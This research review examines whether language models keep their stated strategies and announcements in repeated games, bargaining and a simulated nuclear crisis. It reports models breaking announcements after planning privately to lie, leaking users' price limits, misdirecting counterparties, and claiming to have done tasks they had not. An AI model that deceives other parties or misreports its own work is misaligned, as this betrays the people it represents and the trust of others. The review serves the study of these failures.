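### Testing a stated forgiveness rate

Suppose a model's stated strategy is generous tit-for-tat, forgiving 10 percent of defections. If the model always picks the more likely response to a defection, it never forgives and so plays ordinary tit-for-tat.

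Counting deviations can't reveal this gap, since the stated strategy allows either move after a defection. The researcher has to compare rates instead. If the true forgiveness rate is 10 percent and each decision is independent, the probability of seeing no forgiveness in *n* chances is 0.9^*n*. For 20 chances this is about 12 percent, so a model that follows its statement would quite often show no forgiveness at all. To reject the statement at the 5 percent level, the researcher needs

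*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4,

which means 29 chances without forgiveness. A stated rate of 25 percent would need only 11.

A player can forgive only after the opponent defects. An opponent who always defects gives the player nine opportunities to forgive in a ten-round match, so the researcher needs only four matches. If the opponent defects only once per match, the researcher needs 29.

This test can easily miss a model that forgives, but too rarely. A model that forgives 5 percent of defections has a 77 percent chance of forgiving at least one of 29, and the researcher would then need a larger sample to show that the rate is below 10 percent.

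### Chance between matches and within a match

A model can seem random across many matches but be predictable within each one. Suppose it plays only heads in half of its matches and only tails in the other half. It plays heads 50 percent of the time overall, but an opponent who knows this can predict the rest of a match after one round. A model that alternates between heads and tails also plays heads 50 percent of the time, and an opponent who notices the pattern can win every later round.

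Models do alternate in actual play. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of four open models play 50 rounds of matching pennies with a prompt that named the even mix. When the models answered without reasoning, the three larger ones switched frequently and so chose each side close to half the time. In some matches with random sampling turned off, one player won every round even though both players chose each side exactly half the time.

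Foster found the same habit when models made ten decisions in a row and could see their earlier choices. At even odds, five of the six models switched options in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas independent draws would produce that split in about 12 of 48. At unequal odds, Gemma and Qwen also tended to match their totals for each option to the odds, while the other four models still chose the likelier option almost every time.

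A model with a visible log might likewise forgive exactly every tenth defection. Its forgiveness rate would be right, but an opponent who kept count could time an extra defection for when forgiveness was due. To detect this, researchers have to check when the model forgives as well as how often. Separate matches with identical histories can't reveal the pattern, because each gives the model the same prompt, with no record of what it chose in the others.

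A model can still be exploitable when it makes each choice in a separate request. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit their choices. Over 1,024 independent requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server so rarely that an attacker who targeted it would have succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. With equal odds, the attacker would have succeeded 75 percent of the time.

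### What a random-number tool repairs

In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Yang (2025) distinguishes deciding to randomize from producing randomness. A tool only produces the randomness. Foster gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. The table shows how often they chose an option with a stated probability of 10 percent. It also shows how far an opponent could exceed the equilibrium payoff in the asymmetric game by learning from a sample of the model's choices.

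| Model | 10% option, no tool | 10% option, with tool | Opponent's extra payoff, no tool | Opponent's extra payoff, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 10.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 11.7% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 7.5% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 10.2% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0% | 9.0% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2.1% | 10.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

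When the prompt stated the odds, the tool almost completely solved the problem. In the game, where the models had to find the odds themselves, it worked well only for Haiku and Luna, whose remaining losses were within the margin of error.

The other models failed for different reasons. Gemma used the tool in 98 percent of decisions when the game was symmetric, but in only 7 percent when one prize was four or eight times the base amount. When that larger prize was its own, Gemma mostly chose the action that offered it, although a player's own prize should not affect how often it chooses each action. Nemotron nearly always used the tool but often applied the wrong odds. In one role, it chose an action 31 percent of the time instead of the correct 12.5 percent.

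Running code can provide the same randomness, but only if each run starts from a different seed, the number that determines the program's random sequence. Gu, De and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python, and their programs called a standard random-number function. The results were still not random across runs, apparently because the environment reset the seed each time. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. Asking a model to invent a seed isn't a good substitute. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 27B repeatedly began its supposedly random strings with the same characters.

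If a model claims to forgive 10 percent of defections, a researcher could put a new random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt each round and tell the model that it may use the number. If the model then forgives at about the stated rate, it could follow its stated rule but needed an outside source of randomness. If it still never forgives, the researcher can add an instruction to forgive whenever the number is below 0.1. A model that follows this instruction can use the number correctly, so it must have failed earlier because it did not apply the odds it had stated.

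## Announcements to other players and the moves that follow

A model that tells another player it will cooperate and then defects may have carried out its strategy perfectly, whereas a model that states a forgiveness rate of 10 percent and never forgives has failed to carry out its own. An announcement is meant to influence other players, and a player trying only to maximize its points will send whichever message brings the most useful response. Whether a false announcement is a mistake therefore depends on the game.

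### When a player has reason to tell the truth

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that are not binding and do not directly affect anyone's payoff. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) note in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* that such talk can be "babbling" that tells the listener nothing, but can be informative when the players' interests are close enough.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better if the other cooperates, whatever its own move. It therefore has a reason to announce cooperation whether it intends to cooperate or defect. A sensible listener ignores the announcement because it gives no information about the coming move.

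In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, a player who announces football and is believed gets points only by choosing football, so a false announcement would be a mistake.

Many games lie between these two. In the stag hunt that Lorè and colleagues use, both players get 5 points if both choose A and 1 point if both choose B. If they differ, the player who chose B gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If a player announces A and the partner believes it, the player does best to choose A, which then earns 5 points instead of 3. But a player who intends to choose B for safety gets 3 points instead of 1 if the partner chooses A, and so has a reason to announce A falsely.

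In a repeated game, a false announcement can lower a player's later payoffs. Suppose a partner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the other player breaks a promise to cooperate, then defects for good. This is grim trigger applied to promises, so the other player does at least as well by keeping them under the same condition, a stopping probability *w* of at most 1/2. Breaking a promise carries no such penalty in a last round or against a partner who never reacts.

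### Announcements that the experimenter assigns

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* studies games that are not repeated. The experimenters told each of nine models what it and the other players had announced, then asked for its move. They worked through the possible combinations of announcements in six games, with three to five players. On average, the models made a different move from the one they had announced in 56.6 percent of cases. The rate ranged from 29 percent for Qwen3 30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

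Because the experimenters assigned each possible announcement equally often, a model that ignored its announcement would still match it by chance in half of the cases in the three games with two options and in one sixth of the cases in the three games with six. It would depart from the announcement in 50 and 83 percent of cases, respectively, or 67 percent on average. GPT-5 mini had exactly these departure rates in all six games. As a group, the models kept 43 percent of their promises, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance, so the announcements did influence them, but much less than the 43 percent figure alone suggests.

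The researchers also sorted the departures by who would gain if all the other players did what they had announced. Models departed in 72.9 percent of cases where they could gain without hurting the group, 38.4 percent where they could gain by hurting the group, and 27.7 percent where they could help the group by giving up points. Departures that helped nobody were the rarest, at 19.3 percent.

A judge model, GPT-5.1, rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 departures from promises. Most models' reasoning usually didn't acknowledge that a promise was at stake. The researchers conclude that the models were mostly optimizing payoffs without reflection, rather than deceiving deliberately. However, the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and the models had not made the promises themselves, so they had little reason to discuss them.

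### Private plans, announcements and moves

In *When Agents Lie*, the models wrote their own announcements. Five players played for ten rounds. In each round, every player first stated privately what it intended to do. The players then each announced a move in a fixed order, having seen the earlier announcements. Finally, they saw all the announcements and chose their actual moves. After the round, each player learned what everyone had announced, done and earned, and scored the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Its scores and notes were included in its next planning prompt.

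The researchers used the same six games as in the one-shot study:

- **Diner's Dilemma:** The players split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish.
- **El Farol Bar:** Going to the bar pays 10 points if at most two of the five players go and costs 5 if more do. Staying home pays nothing.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** A volunteer gets nothing and everyone else gets 1 point, but if nobody volunteers, all lose 5.
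- **Tragedy of the Commons:** Each player catches up to five fish, and all get nothing if the total exceeds 15.
- **Public Goods:** Each player puts up to five tokens into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally.
- **Weakest Link:** Each player chooses a costly effort from 0 to 5, and the reward depends on the lowest effort.

The table shows how often each model broke its announcement when all five players were copies of it. Each figure is based on 1,000 decisions. The number in parentheses is the premeditation rate, the share of broken announcements that already differed from the model's private plan.

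| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98.1%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49.3% (32.3%) | 36.6% (73.8%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44.4%) | 65.7% (87.1%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% (54.2%) | 53.8% (89.2%) | 10.1% (27.7%) |
| Public Goods | 25.5% (92.2%) | 19.8% (91.9%) | 87.6% (94.6%) |
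| Weakest Link | 15.3% (75.8%) | 0% (–) | 25.0% (75.2%) |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude broke between 0 and 61.9 percent of its announcements depending on the game, and GPT-5.2 between 15.3 and 96.7 percent. Across all 18 combinations, the models broke 49 percent of their announcements, and 79 percent of those had already differed from the plan.

The premeditation rate was below half for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma (4.5 percent) and El Farol, for Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons, and for Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma. The researchers describe only GPT-5.2's result in the Volunteer's Dilemma as an exception.

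The structure of the games may explain much of this. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, one option earns a player the most whatever the others do, so the others' announcements give the player no reason to change its plan. The premeditation rates in those games are all above 90 percent. In the games with low rates, the best move depends on what the others do. For example, a player who plans to volunteer, says so, and then hears someone else offer to volunteer can gain a point by backing out.

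A player that backs out may have planned to do so. The planning prompt asks how the player will react to the others' announcements, but the premeditation rate uses only the action the player said it intended. So if a player plans to volunteer unless someone else does, the researchers' scoring can count its withdrawal as impulsive.

### What the premeditation rate measures

For each decision, write *plan* for the privately intended action, *said* for the announced one and *did* for the final one. The printed formula for the premeditation rate is

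(number of cases where *did* ≠ *said* and *said* ≠ *plan*) / (number of cases where *did* ≠ *said*).

The formula does not require the final action to match the plan. This makes no difference with only two options, because an action and a plan that both differ from the announcement must be the same. With six options, however, a player could plan to catch two fish, announce three and catch five. The formula counts this as premeditated, although the paper's text excludes such cases. The four published categories add up to 100 percent with no separate category for these cases, so the rates for the three games with six options may be too high.

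An announcement can also differ from the plan because the player changed its mind. Every player except the first hears other announcements before making its own, and may then truthfully announce a new intention. In 22 percent of Claude's decisions in El Farol, the announcement differed from the plan and the move then matched the announcement. The researchers label this pattern "intended deceptive", but an honest change of plan would look the same.

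The published categories allow a more direct comparison of how well the two statements predict moves. The table covers the three two-option games, where there is no ambiguity.

| Game and model | Move matched the private plan | Move matched the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5% | 73.3% |
| Diner's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 1.6% |
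| El Farol Bar, GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| El Farol Bar, Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 63.4% |
| El Farol Bar, Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 1.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4% | 38.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, Llama 4 Maverick | 90.5% | 34.3% |

In the Diner's Dilemma, the private plan almost always matched the player's move. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's private plan predicted its move only slightly better than chance, and its public announcement was more accurate. A private statement is therefore not necessarily more accurate than a public one, especially if the player makes it before learning something relevant.

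The prompts may also have strengthened the link between plan and move. Both the announcement prompt and the final prompt repeat the player's plan, so a model can follow it by copying a word. In the poker study, models likewise almost always made the move they had just written down. The final prompt also stresses that the "ACTUAL" choice is private, although everyone sees it after the round, and this may encourage a model to treat the announcement and the move separately. The researchers caution that a plan is generated text and may not reflect the process that produces the move.

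### Broken promises that help the other players

A high rate of broken announcements does not necessarily mean a high rate of exploitation, as the Diner's Dilemma shows. Five players split a bill equally, and each player's payoff is the value of its dish minus its share of the bill. A cheap dish costs 2 dollars and is worth 5 to the diner, while an expensive one costs 8 and is worth 10. Switching from the cheap dish to the expensive one gives a player 5 more in value and adds 6 to the bill, of which each player pays 1.20. The player therefore gains 3.80 whatever the others order, and each of the other four loses 1.20. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each player earns 5 − 2 = 3, and if everyone orders the expensive one, each earns 10 − 8 = 2.

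GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their announcements about equally often in this game, in 96.7 and 98.4 percent of decisions. The GPT-5.2 players announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each. The Llama players did the reverse and earned 2.99. Although the Llama players' orders were almost perfectly cooperative, they gave each other an average trust score of 1.07, where 1 means that a player will definitely defect or lie.

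Llama behaved similarly in El Farol. Its payoffs imply that nearly every player stayed home in nearly every round, so the announcements it broke, 98.6 percent of the total, must have been announcements to go. Breaking them did not harm the other players but served no purpose, since two players could have gone and earned 10 points each.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, the older Llama 3.3 70B did much the same with assigned announcements, ordering the cheap dish every time the experimenters had it announce the expensive one. It is unclear why these models behave this way. Ordering the expensive dish is the best response to any announcement, so announcing it brings no obvious advantage. A count of broken announcements is of little use for assessing how a model will treat its partners unless it also shows whether each break helped or hurt them.

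### Changes over the ten rounds

The printed prompts in *When Agents Lie* do not mention later rounds, so a player in the first round had no sign that it had a reputation to protect, and several models at first broke nearly all their announcements. The table shows how these rates changed in some of the combinations.

| Game and model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
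| Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| Public Goods, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Public Goods, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Tragedy of the Commons, Claude Opus 4.6 | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| Weakest Link, Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

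When the rate falls, announcements match moves more closely, but either could have changed. Claude's payoff in the Diner's Dilemma was 2.00 in almost every round, which means its players kept ordering the expensive dish. Its rate fell because they mostly stopped claiming otherwise. By the last round of Public Goods, GPT-5.2 had similarly become honest about contributing almost nothing. The average payoff in that game is 5 plus half the average contribution, so its last-round payoff of 5.03 implies an average contribution of 0.06 tokens. Claude earned 6.07 in its last round of the same game, which implies an average contribution of about 2.1 tokens, so it had become more cooperative as well as more honest.

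The researchers found a rising rate only for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. They suggest that it learned to rely on other players to volunteer. If so, this did not help, because all five players were copies of the same model. The average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last. The average over all ten rounds was −0.73, which implies that nobody volunteered in between 15 and 26 percent of rounds.

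### Players who treat announcements differently

The researchers also had different models play in the same game. A single Llama player among four GPT-5.2 players in the Diner's Dilemma earned 0.82 points per round when it announced first, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude players it earned 0.02, and they earned 2.62. The Llama player did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The researchers' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments and responds to them in good faith, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

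This explanation does not fit the all-Llama groups well. Players in those groups heard the others announce the expensive dish and still ordered the cheap one, so they were not simply following what they heard. The payoffs also show that Llama adjusted to its partners. If the other four players always ordered the expensive dish, a Llama player earned −1.80 with the cheap dish and 2.00 with the expensive one. On that assumption, Llama's average of 0.82 among GPT-5.2 players implies that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31 percent of rounds, and its average of 0.02 among Claude players implies about 52 percent. With copies of itself, it almost always ordered the cheap dish. Llama may have been learning from the others' moves, but too slowly or incompletely to protect itself.

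When one Claude player joined four GPT-5.2 players, everyone ordered the expensive dish in every round. In the first round, both models falsely announced the cheap dish about nine times out of ten, but by the fourth, both truthfully announced the expensive one. Their trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 over those rounds, while their payoffs stayed at 2.00. The scores evidently measured whether players kept their word, which a player can do while defecting in every round.

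### Signals in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied signals in a less abstract setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, publicly signaled what it would do, and then privately chose its action. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number, up to 1,000, that the models did not see. Tactical nuclear strikes began at 450.

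The models' actions matched their signals about 70 percent of the time overall. The rate was 72 to 75 percent for Claude and GPT-5.2 but only 50 percent for Gemini. Claude's reliability depended on how aggressive its action was:

| Level of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Below its signal | Above its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Over 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

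Payne interprets Claude's play as a deliberate strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and going beyond its signals when they are high. The broken signals did little visible damage to Claude's reputation. Its opponents rated its short-term credibility as high in 51 percent of their assessments and low in 8 percent.

Part of the pattern could come from grouping the turns by action. Suppose a model signals 300 on every turn and then picks 100 or 600 at random. All its low actions will be below its signal and all its high ones above it, even though the signal is equally unreliable throughout. Opponents also need to know what action to expect after a given signal, which this grouping doesn't show. Grouping the turns by signal would show whether Claude's low signals were more trustworthy than its high ones.

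The evidence that Claude meant to deceive is also weaker than it appears. In one case, Claude signaled 175 and chose 850. Payne quotes Claude's explanation as an acknowledgment of the strategy, but the explanation doesn't mention the signal. In it, Claude justifies going above the action it predicted from its opponent, as the prompt required. The models also did not record an intended action before they signaled, so a planned lie is hard to distinguish from a change of mind.

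The signals also differ from ordinary announcements because an opponent saw each one only on the next turn, together with the action it described. A false signal therefore could not mislead the opponent about that action, only about how to interpret later signals.

The study's most dramatic example is a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini with a deadline at turn 20. GPT-5.2 signaled 175 and chose 175 on turn 17, then signaled 350 and chose only 80 on turn 18. On turn 19 it signaled 725 (an expanded nuclear campaign), and the recorded action was 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). The gap on turn 19 may not have been GPT-5.2's choice, because the simulation included random accidents that raised 5 to 15 percent of nuclear-level actions by one to three steps. According to the main text, GPT-5.2 chose 725 and an accident raised it to 1,000, but according to some of the notes, the model chose 1,000.

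If the main text is right, GPT-5.2 did exactly what it had signaled. Its written rationale, which describes several tactical strikes limited to military targets, supports this version. The case is therefore not clear evidence of a broken signal. The mismatch was on the previous turn, when GPT-5.2 did less than it had signaled. To avoid such confusion, researchers should compare a signal with the action the model chose and record accidents separately.

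### How announcing changes later play

An announcement may also affect the player who makes it. Lorè and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 19,200 ten-round matches between copies of the same model. They used the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two related games, each with six cover stories. In half the matches, both players wrote a one-sentence message before every move.

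Players changed their move from one round to the next in 63.8 percent of cases without messages and 18.9 percent with them. With messages, play became significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and cover story. It became less steady in five, all with a social or team story.

Two models account for most of the change. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched moves in 94.4 percent of cases and Granite 3.3 8B in 91.7 percent. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma 2 9B and 8 in Falcon 3 7B. A player who draws each move independently switches at most half the time, so without messages Qwen and Granite were systematically alternating, as others did in matching pennies. Mutual retaliation does not explain most of this alternation. Two tit-for-tat players can alternate only by making opposite moves, but in two of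 the games, most pairs that alternated throughout made the same move as each other in every round.

The content of the messages explains only part of this. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with the history held fixed, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. Unrelated text in its place lowered the rate by 7.4 points. Presenting the same unrelated text as a message from the partner raised switching by 8.2 points, so Qwen's play also depended on whether the text seemed to come from the partner.

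The study did not measure whether players kept their promises, and steadier play does not show that they did. A player could announce A and play B in every round without ever switching. Steadiness is not always desirable either, since tit-for-tat requires a player to switch whenever its partner does. In these matches, however, messages shifted play towards both players choosing A, and average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round.

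If a researcher collects a model's case-by-case plan in a game without messages and then lets the players talk, the messages alone may change the moves, which would affect any comparison between the plan and the play. None of the four models was a large or reasoning model, so a steadying effect this large may be limited to small models that would otherwise alternate.

### Promises that an agent cannot keep

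A player can also break a promise because it was never able to keep it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in ordinary assistants. A chatbot that promises to remind a user tomorrow, but has no scheduling tool and runs only when the user writes, cannot keep its promise whatever it intends. Unlike a broken promise in a game, an impossible promise can be identified when it is made, by checking it against the model's tools and memory.

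The researchers gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder or a callback. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and no description of their limits. They promised something they could not do in 37.2 percent of replies and claimed to have already done something they had not in another 8.7 percent, a combined failure rate of 45.9 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 percent of replies, although it was also the judge that labeled the replies. The judge was somewhat too strict with the open models, but they failed in at least 31.5 percent of replies even if every disputed case is counted in their favor.

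Telling the open models about their limits reduced the failure rate from 45.9 to 25.0 percent when they had no tools. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, and some of the remaining failures were reminders that the models promised but did not set. For 7.6 percent of the promises that required a tool, the model had the right tool and did not use it.

None of these requests was a game, but players in repeated games face similar limits. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, five players could take turns, each promising to volunteer in a particular round. The printed prompts in *When Agents Lie* carry forward a player's notes about the others, but not its own earlier announcements. A player that promised in round 2 to volunteer in round 5 would have no record of the promise by then. A model with no source of randomness would also have trouble keeping a promise to forgive one defection in ten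 at random.

A researcher can test whether a player broke a promise because it had no record of it by adding the promise to the prompt and running the game again. If a player that had promised to volunteer in round 5 now does so, it was willing to keep its word but lacked the record. If it still refuses, and it had written a private plan to refuse before making the promise, the promise was probably a lie.

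## What statements can show about a model's bargaining disposition

People who are about to deal with a model need to know what it will do. A model's bargaining disposition is its tendency to concede, insist, retaliate, forgive or keep promises when interests partly conflict. The easiest way to learn about this disposition is to ask the model or read what its developer has published.

### Who would rely on a statement, and for what

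A developer may want to know whether its agents would get into damaging conflicts with other companies' agents. A principal (the person or company an agent negotiates for) wants to know whether the agent will hold out for a good price and stay within its limits. The counterparty wants to know whether to believe the agent's promises and threats. One statement rarely answers all three questions. For example, "I always keep my word" is useful to a counterparty, but the principal can't learn from it whether the agent will get a good price.

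How an agent responds to threats matters to all of them. Suppose a supplier demands $10,000 on top of an agreed price and will otherwise withhold a delivery, which would cost the buyer $30,000 and the supplier $5,000. If the buyer's agent pays with probability *p*, and the supplier always carries out a threat that fails, the supplier gains on average

10,000*p* − 5,000(1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. An agent that pays more often than that makes threats profitable. An agent that never pays makes them unprofitable, but if the supplier threatens anyway, the two sides lose $35,000 between them. A principal who fears exploitation may therefore want a firmer agent than a developer who fears conflict. The same model may also negotiate for thousands of principals, so a supplier who learns *p* from one of them can use it against the others.

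Counterparties may also treat an agent differently from the person it represents. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and US to judge how socially appropriate various offers and rejections were. They paid participants for matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure shared norms rather than personal preferences. People considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a human, but no less appropriate for a machine to reject an offer than for a human to do so. The study measured judgments rather than choices, but it also cites an experiment in which people demanded more when a language model made the offer. An agent that makes exactly the offers its user would have made may therefore be rejected more often, which would make its response to rejection more important.

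### What developers have published

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic released its current document in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). *Claude’s Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says that when Claude negotiates, it should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. It also says Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat clearly adversarial agents with suspicion.

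Under the rule on honesty, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it's interacting with", though it may decline to share information. Claude, acting for a buyer, could therefore refuse to reveal the buyer's limit but could not invent a lower one. Bluffing is harder to classify because Askell and Carlsmith exempt statements that both speakers know are not sincere, and experienced negotiators might disagree about whether "this is my final offer" is one of them.

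OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) also bars models from misleading third parties, but only by default. A user or developer can override this with an explicit instruction, though using a model to mislead others may still violate OpenAI's usage policies. An instruction such as "tell them we have a cheaper offer" might permit a lie, but "get me the best price" would not. The two documents therefore imply different behavior when a principal asks the model to make a false claim.

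They may also differ on keeping secrets. When an instruction is explicitly marked confidential, OpenAI prefers that the model refuse to answer, but it ranks a direct lie above revealing the information. It expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use and to come mostly from users trying to trick the model. In a negotiation, however, it is normal to ask about the other side's limit. If a confidential price limit counts as this kind of instruction, a persistent counterparty could routinely create such cases.

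The *Model Spec* also covers the principal's limits. An agent should agree on a scope with the user, such as a maximum cost and a deadline, and ask before exceeding it, even if exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest. In one example, a car-selling bot refuses a customer who tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries mention rules for teenagers, false premises and a new section on capabilities and limits, but no change to the rule about misleading third parties.

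### What an intended disposition leaves open

These documents are evidence of how a developer wants its model to behave. Unlike the policies in earlier experiments, they are not plans the model wrote for a particular game, and they act mainly through training rather than the prompt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of current behavior. Training can lag behind the document, teach something inconsistent with it or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently elsewhere. Askell and Carlsmith likewise accept that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

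The constitution is also deliberately less specific than a strategy. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, and acknowledge that this makes behavior less predictable and harder to evaluate. They see more reason for rules where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. The supplier's threat is such a case, because the supplier gains from making it only if the agent might give in.

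A model's description of how it bargains adds little evidence if it repeats what its developer has written. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution in training, so if Claude describes itself as an honest negotiator, that description may come from the constitution. The match between the two doesn't independently confirm how Claude negotiates.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models comply with its Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 clauses and GPT-5 Thinking to grade the replies. Compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test averages fewer than three conversations per clause, too few to give a reliable failure rate for any single clause. It also uses everyday text conversations and leaves out agentic and adversarial ones, and a negotiation in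 which the other side applies pressure is usually both. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

### Compliance when an agent bargains

Tests built around negotiation find much larger failures. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) gave each of 17 models 1,435 scenarios in which it bargained for a user under pressure. The rate at which models represented the user faithfully ranged from 6 to 75 percent. A simple rule-based agent that saw only the observable state of the negotiation reached 92 percent, so faithful representation was possible in most of the scenarios.

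Whether an agent appears to follow an instruction depends on which part of the instruction a test checks. In 16 of the 17 models, the agent told the other side its user's limit more often than it broke that limit. Depending on the model, agents disclosed the limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations and breached it or were similarly disloyal in 1 to 26 percent. If an agent tells the seller that it may pay up to $120, the seller has little reason to accept $100, but the agent would still pass a test that checked only the final price against the limit.

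Checking only for lies also misses some deception. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for users settled who would take on which task. Of 135 agents that pursued a particular task for their user, 41 made false claims. Another 66 would have passed a test for false claims but still misdirected the other side, for example by presenting the user's lack of preparation as a chance to learn. Adding "never lie on Alice's behalf" to the prompt made little difference, with false claims from 30 in 100 agents in one condition and 28 in the other. With only five models, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, but the instruction did not make the agents honest.

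One of its controls helps separate a sincere mistake from an excuse. The user, Alice, had a 4 p.m. commitment that she could move. Some agents described it as fixed when this helped her avoid an unwanted task. Without that motive, agents treated the commitment as movable, so a misreading of her calendar is unlikely.

Written policies can help agents handle promises correctly, but only in some situations. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests whether an agent knows who can free it from a commitment. When a chat participant other than the person owed the promise told the agent to drop it, GPT-6.1 Sol responded correctly 17 percent of the time without a policy and 83 percent with one. Qwen3.8 27B improved from 11 to 75 percent. The policy worked mainly by making agents consult someone before acting. It did not correct smaller models' mistakes when the message came from the person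 owed the promise. A single promise-keeping rate would hide the difference between these two situations.

### The argument from rare branches

These failures support a broader case against relying on statements. A bargaining disposition does the most good or harm in unusual situations, such as a threat, a betrayal or a final offer. Ordinary negotiations seldom reach these situations, so data from them leave that part of the strategy untested. People may therefore ask the model what it would do, but they have no record to check its answer against.

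A model's statement about how it bargains is not much help if it is wrong about threats, even if it is right about everything else. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 negotiations, 10 of which involve a threat, and its statement is wrong only about those 10. The statement correctly describes 99 percent of the negotiations, but if the agent pays $10,000 each time someone threatens it, the other 1 percent cost $100,000.

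The lack of threats can be misleading. If suppliers know that a buyer refuses to pay when threatened, they have little reason to threaten it, and its record will contain no refusals. A buyer that would pay immediately has the same record if nobody has threatened it, so peaceful trading cannot distinguish the two, however long it continues.

The argument is sound as a warning about records from deployment, but weaker as a claim that rare branches are hard to check, because a researcher can stage a threat whenever one is needed. An agent that refused 59 threats in a row would be shown, with 95 percent confidence, to give in less than 5 percent of the time, by the same calculation as for a forgiveness rate. Waiting for 59 natural threats would take about 5,900 negotiations at the rate above. Eight refusals in a row would be enough to show that the agent gives in less than one third of the time,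 the point at which the supplier's threats stop being profitable.

Staged tests can be unreliable too, since reformatting a prompt can change a model's play, but that does not make the model's statements more accurate. Because of this sensitivity, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* recommends stronger checks for stronger claims, with the strictest for claims about policy and interventions.

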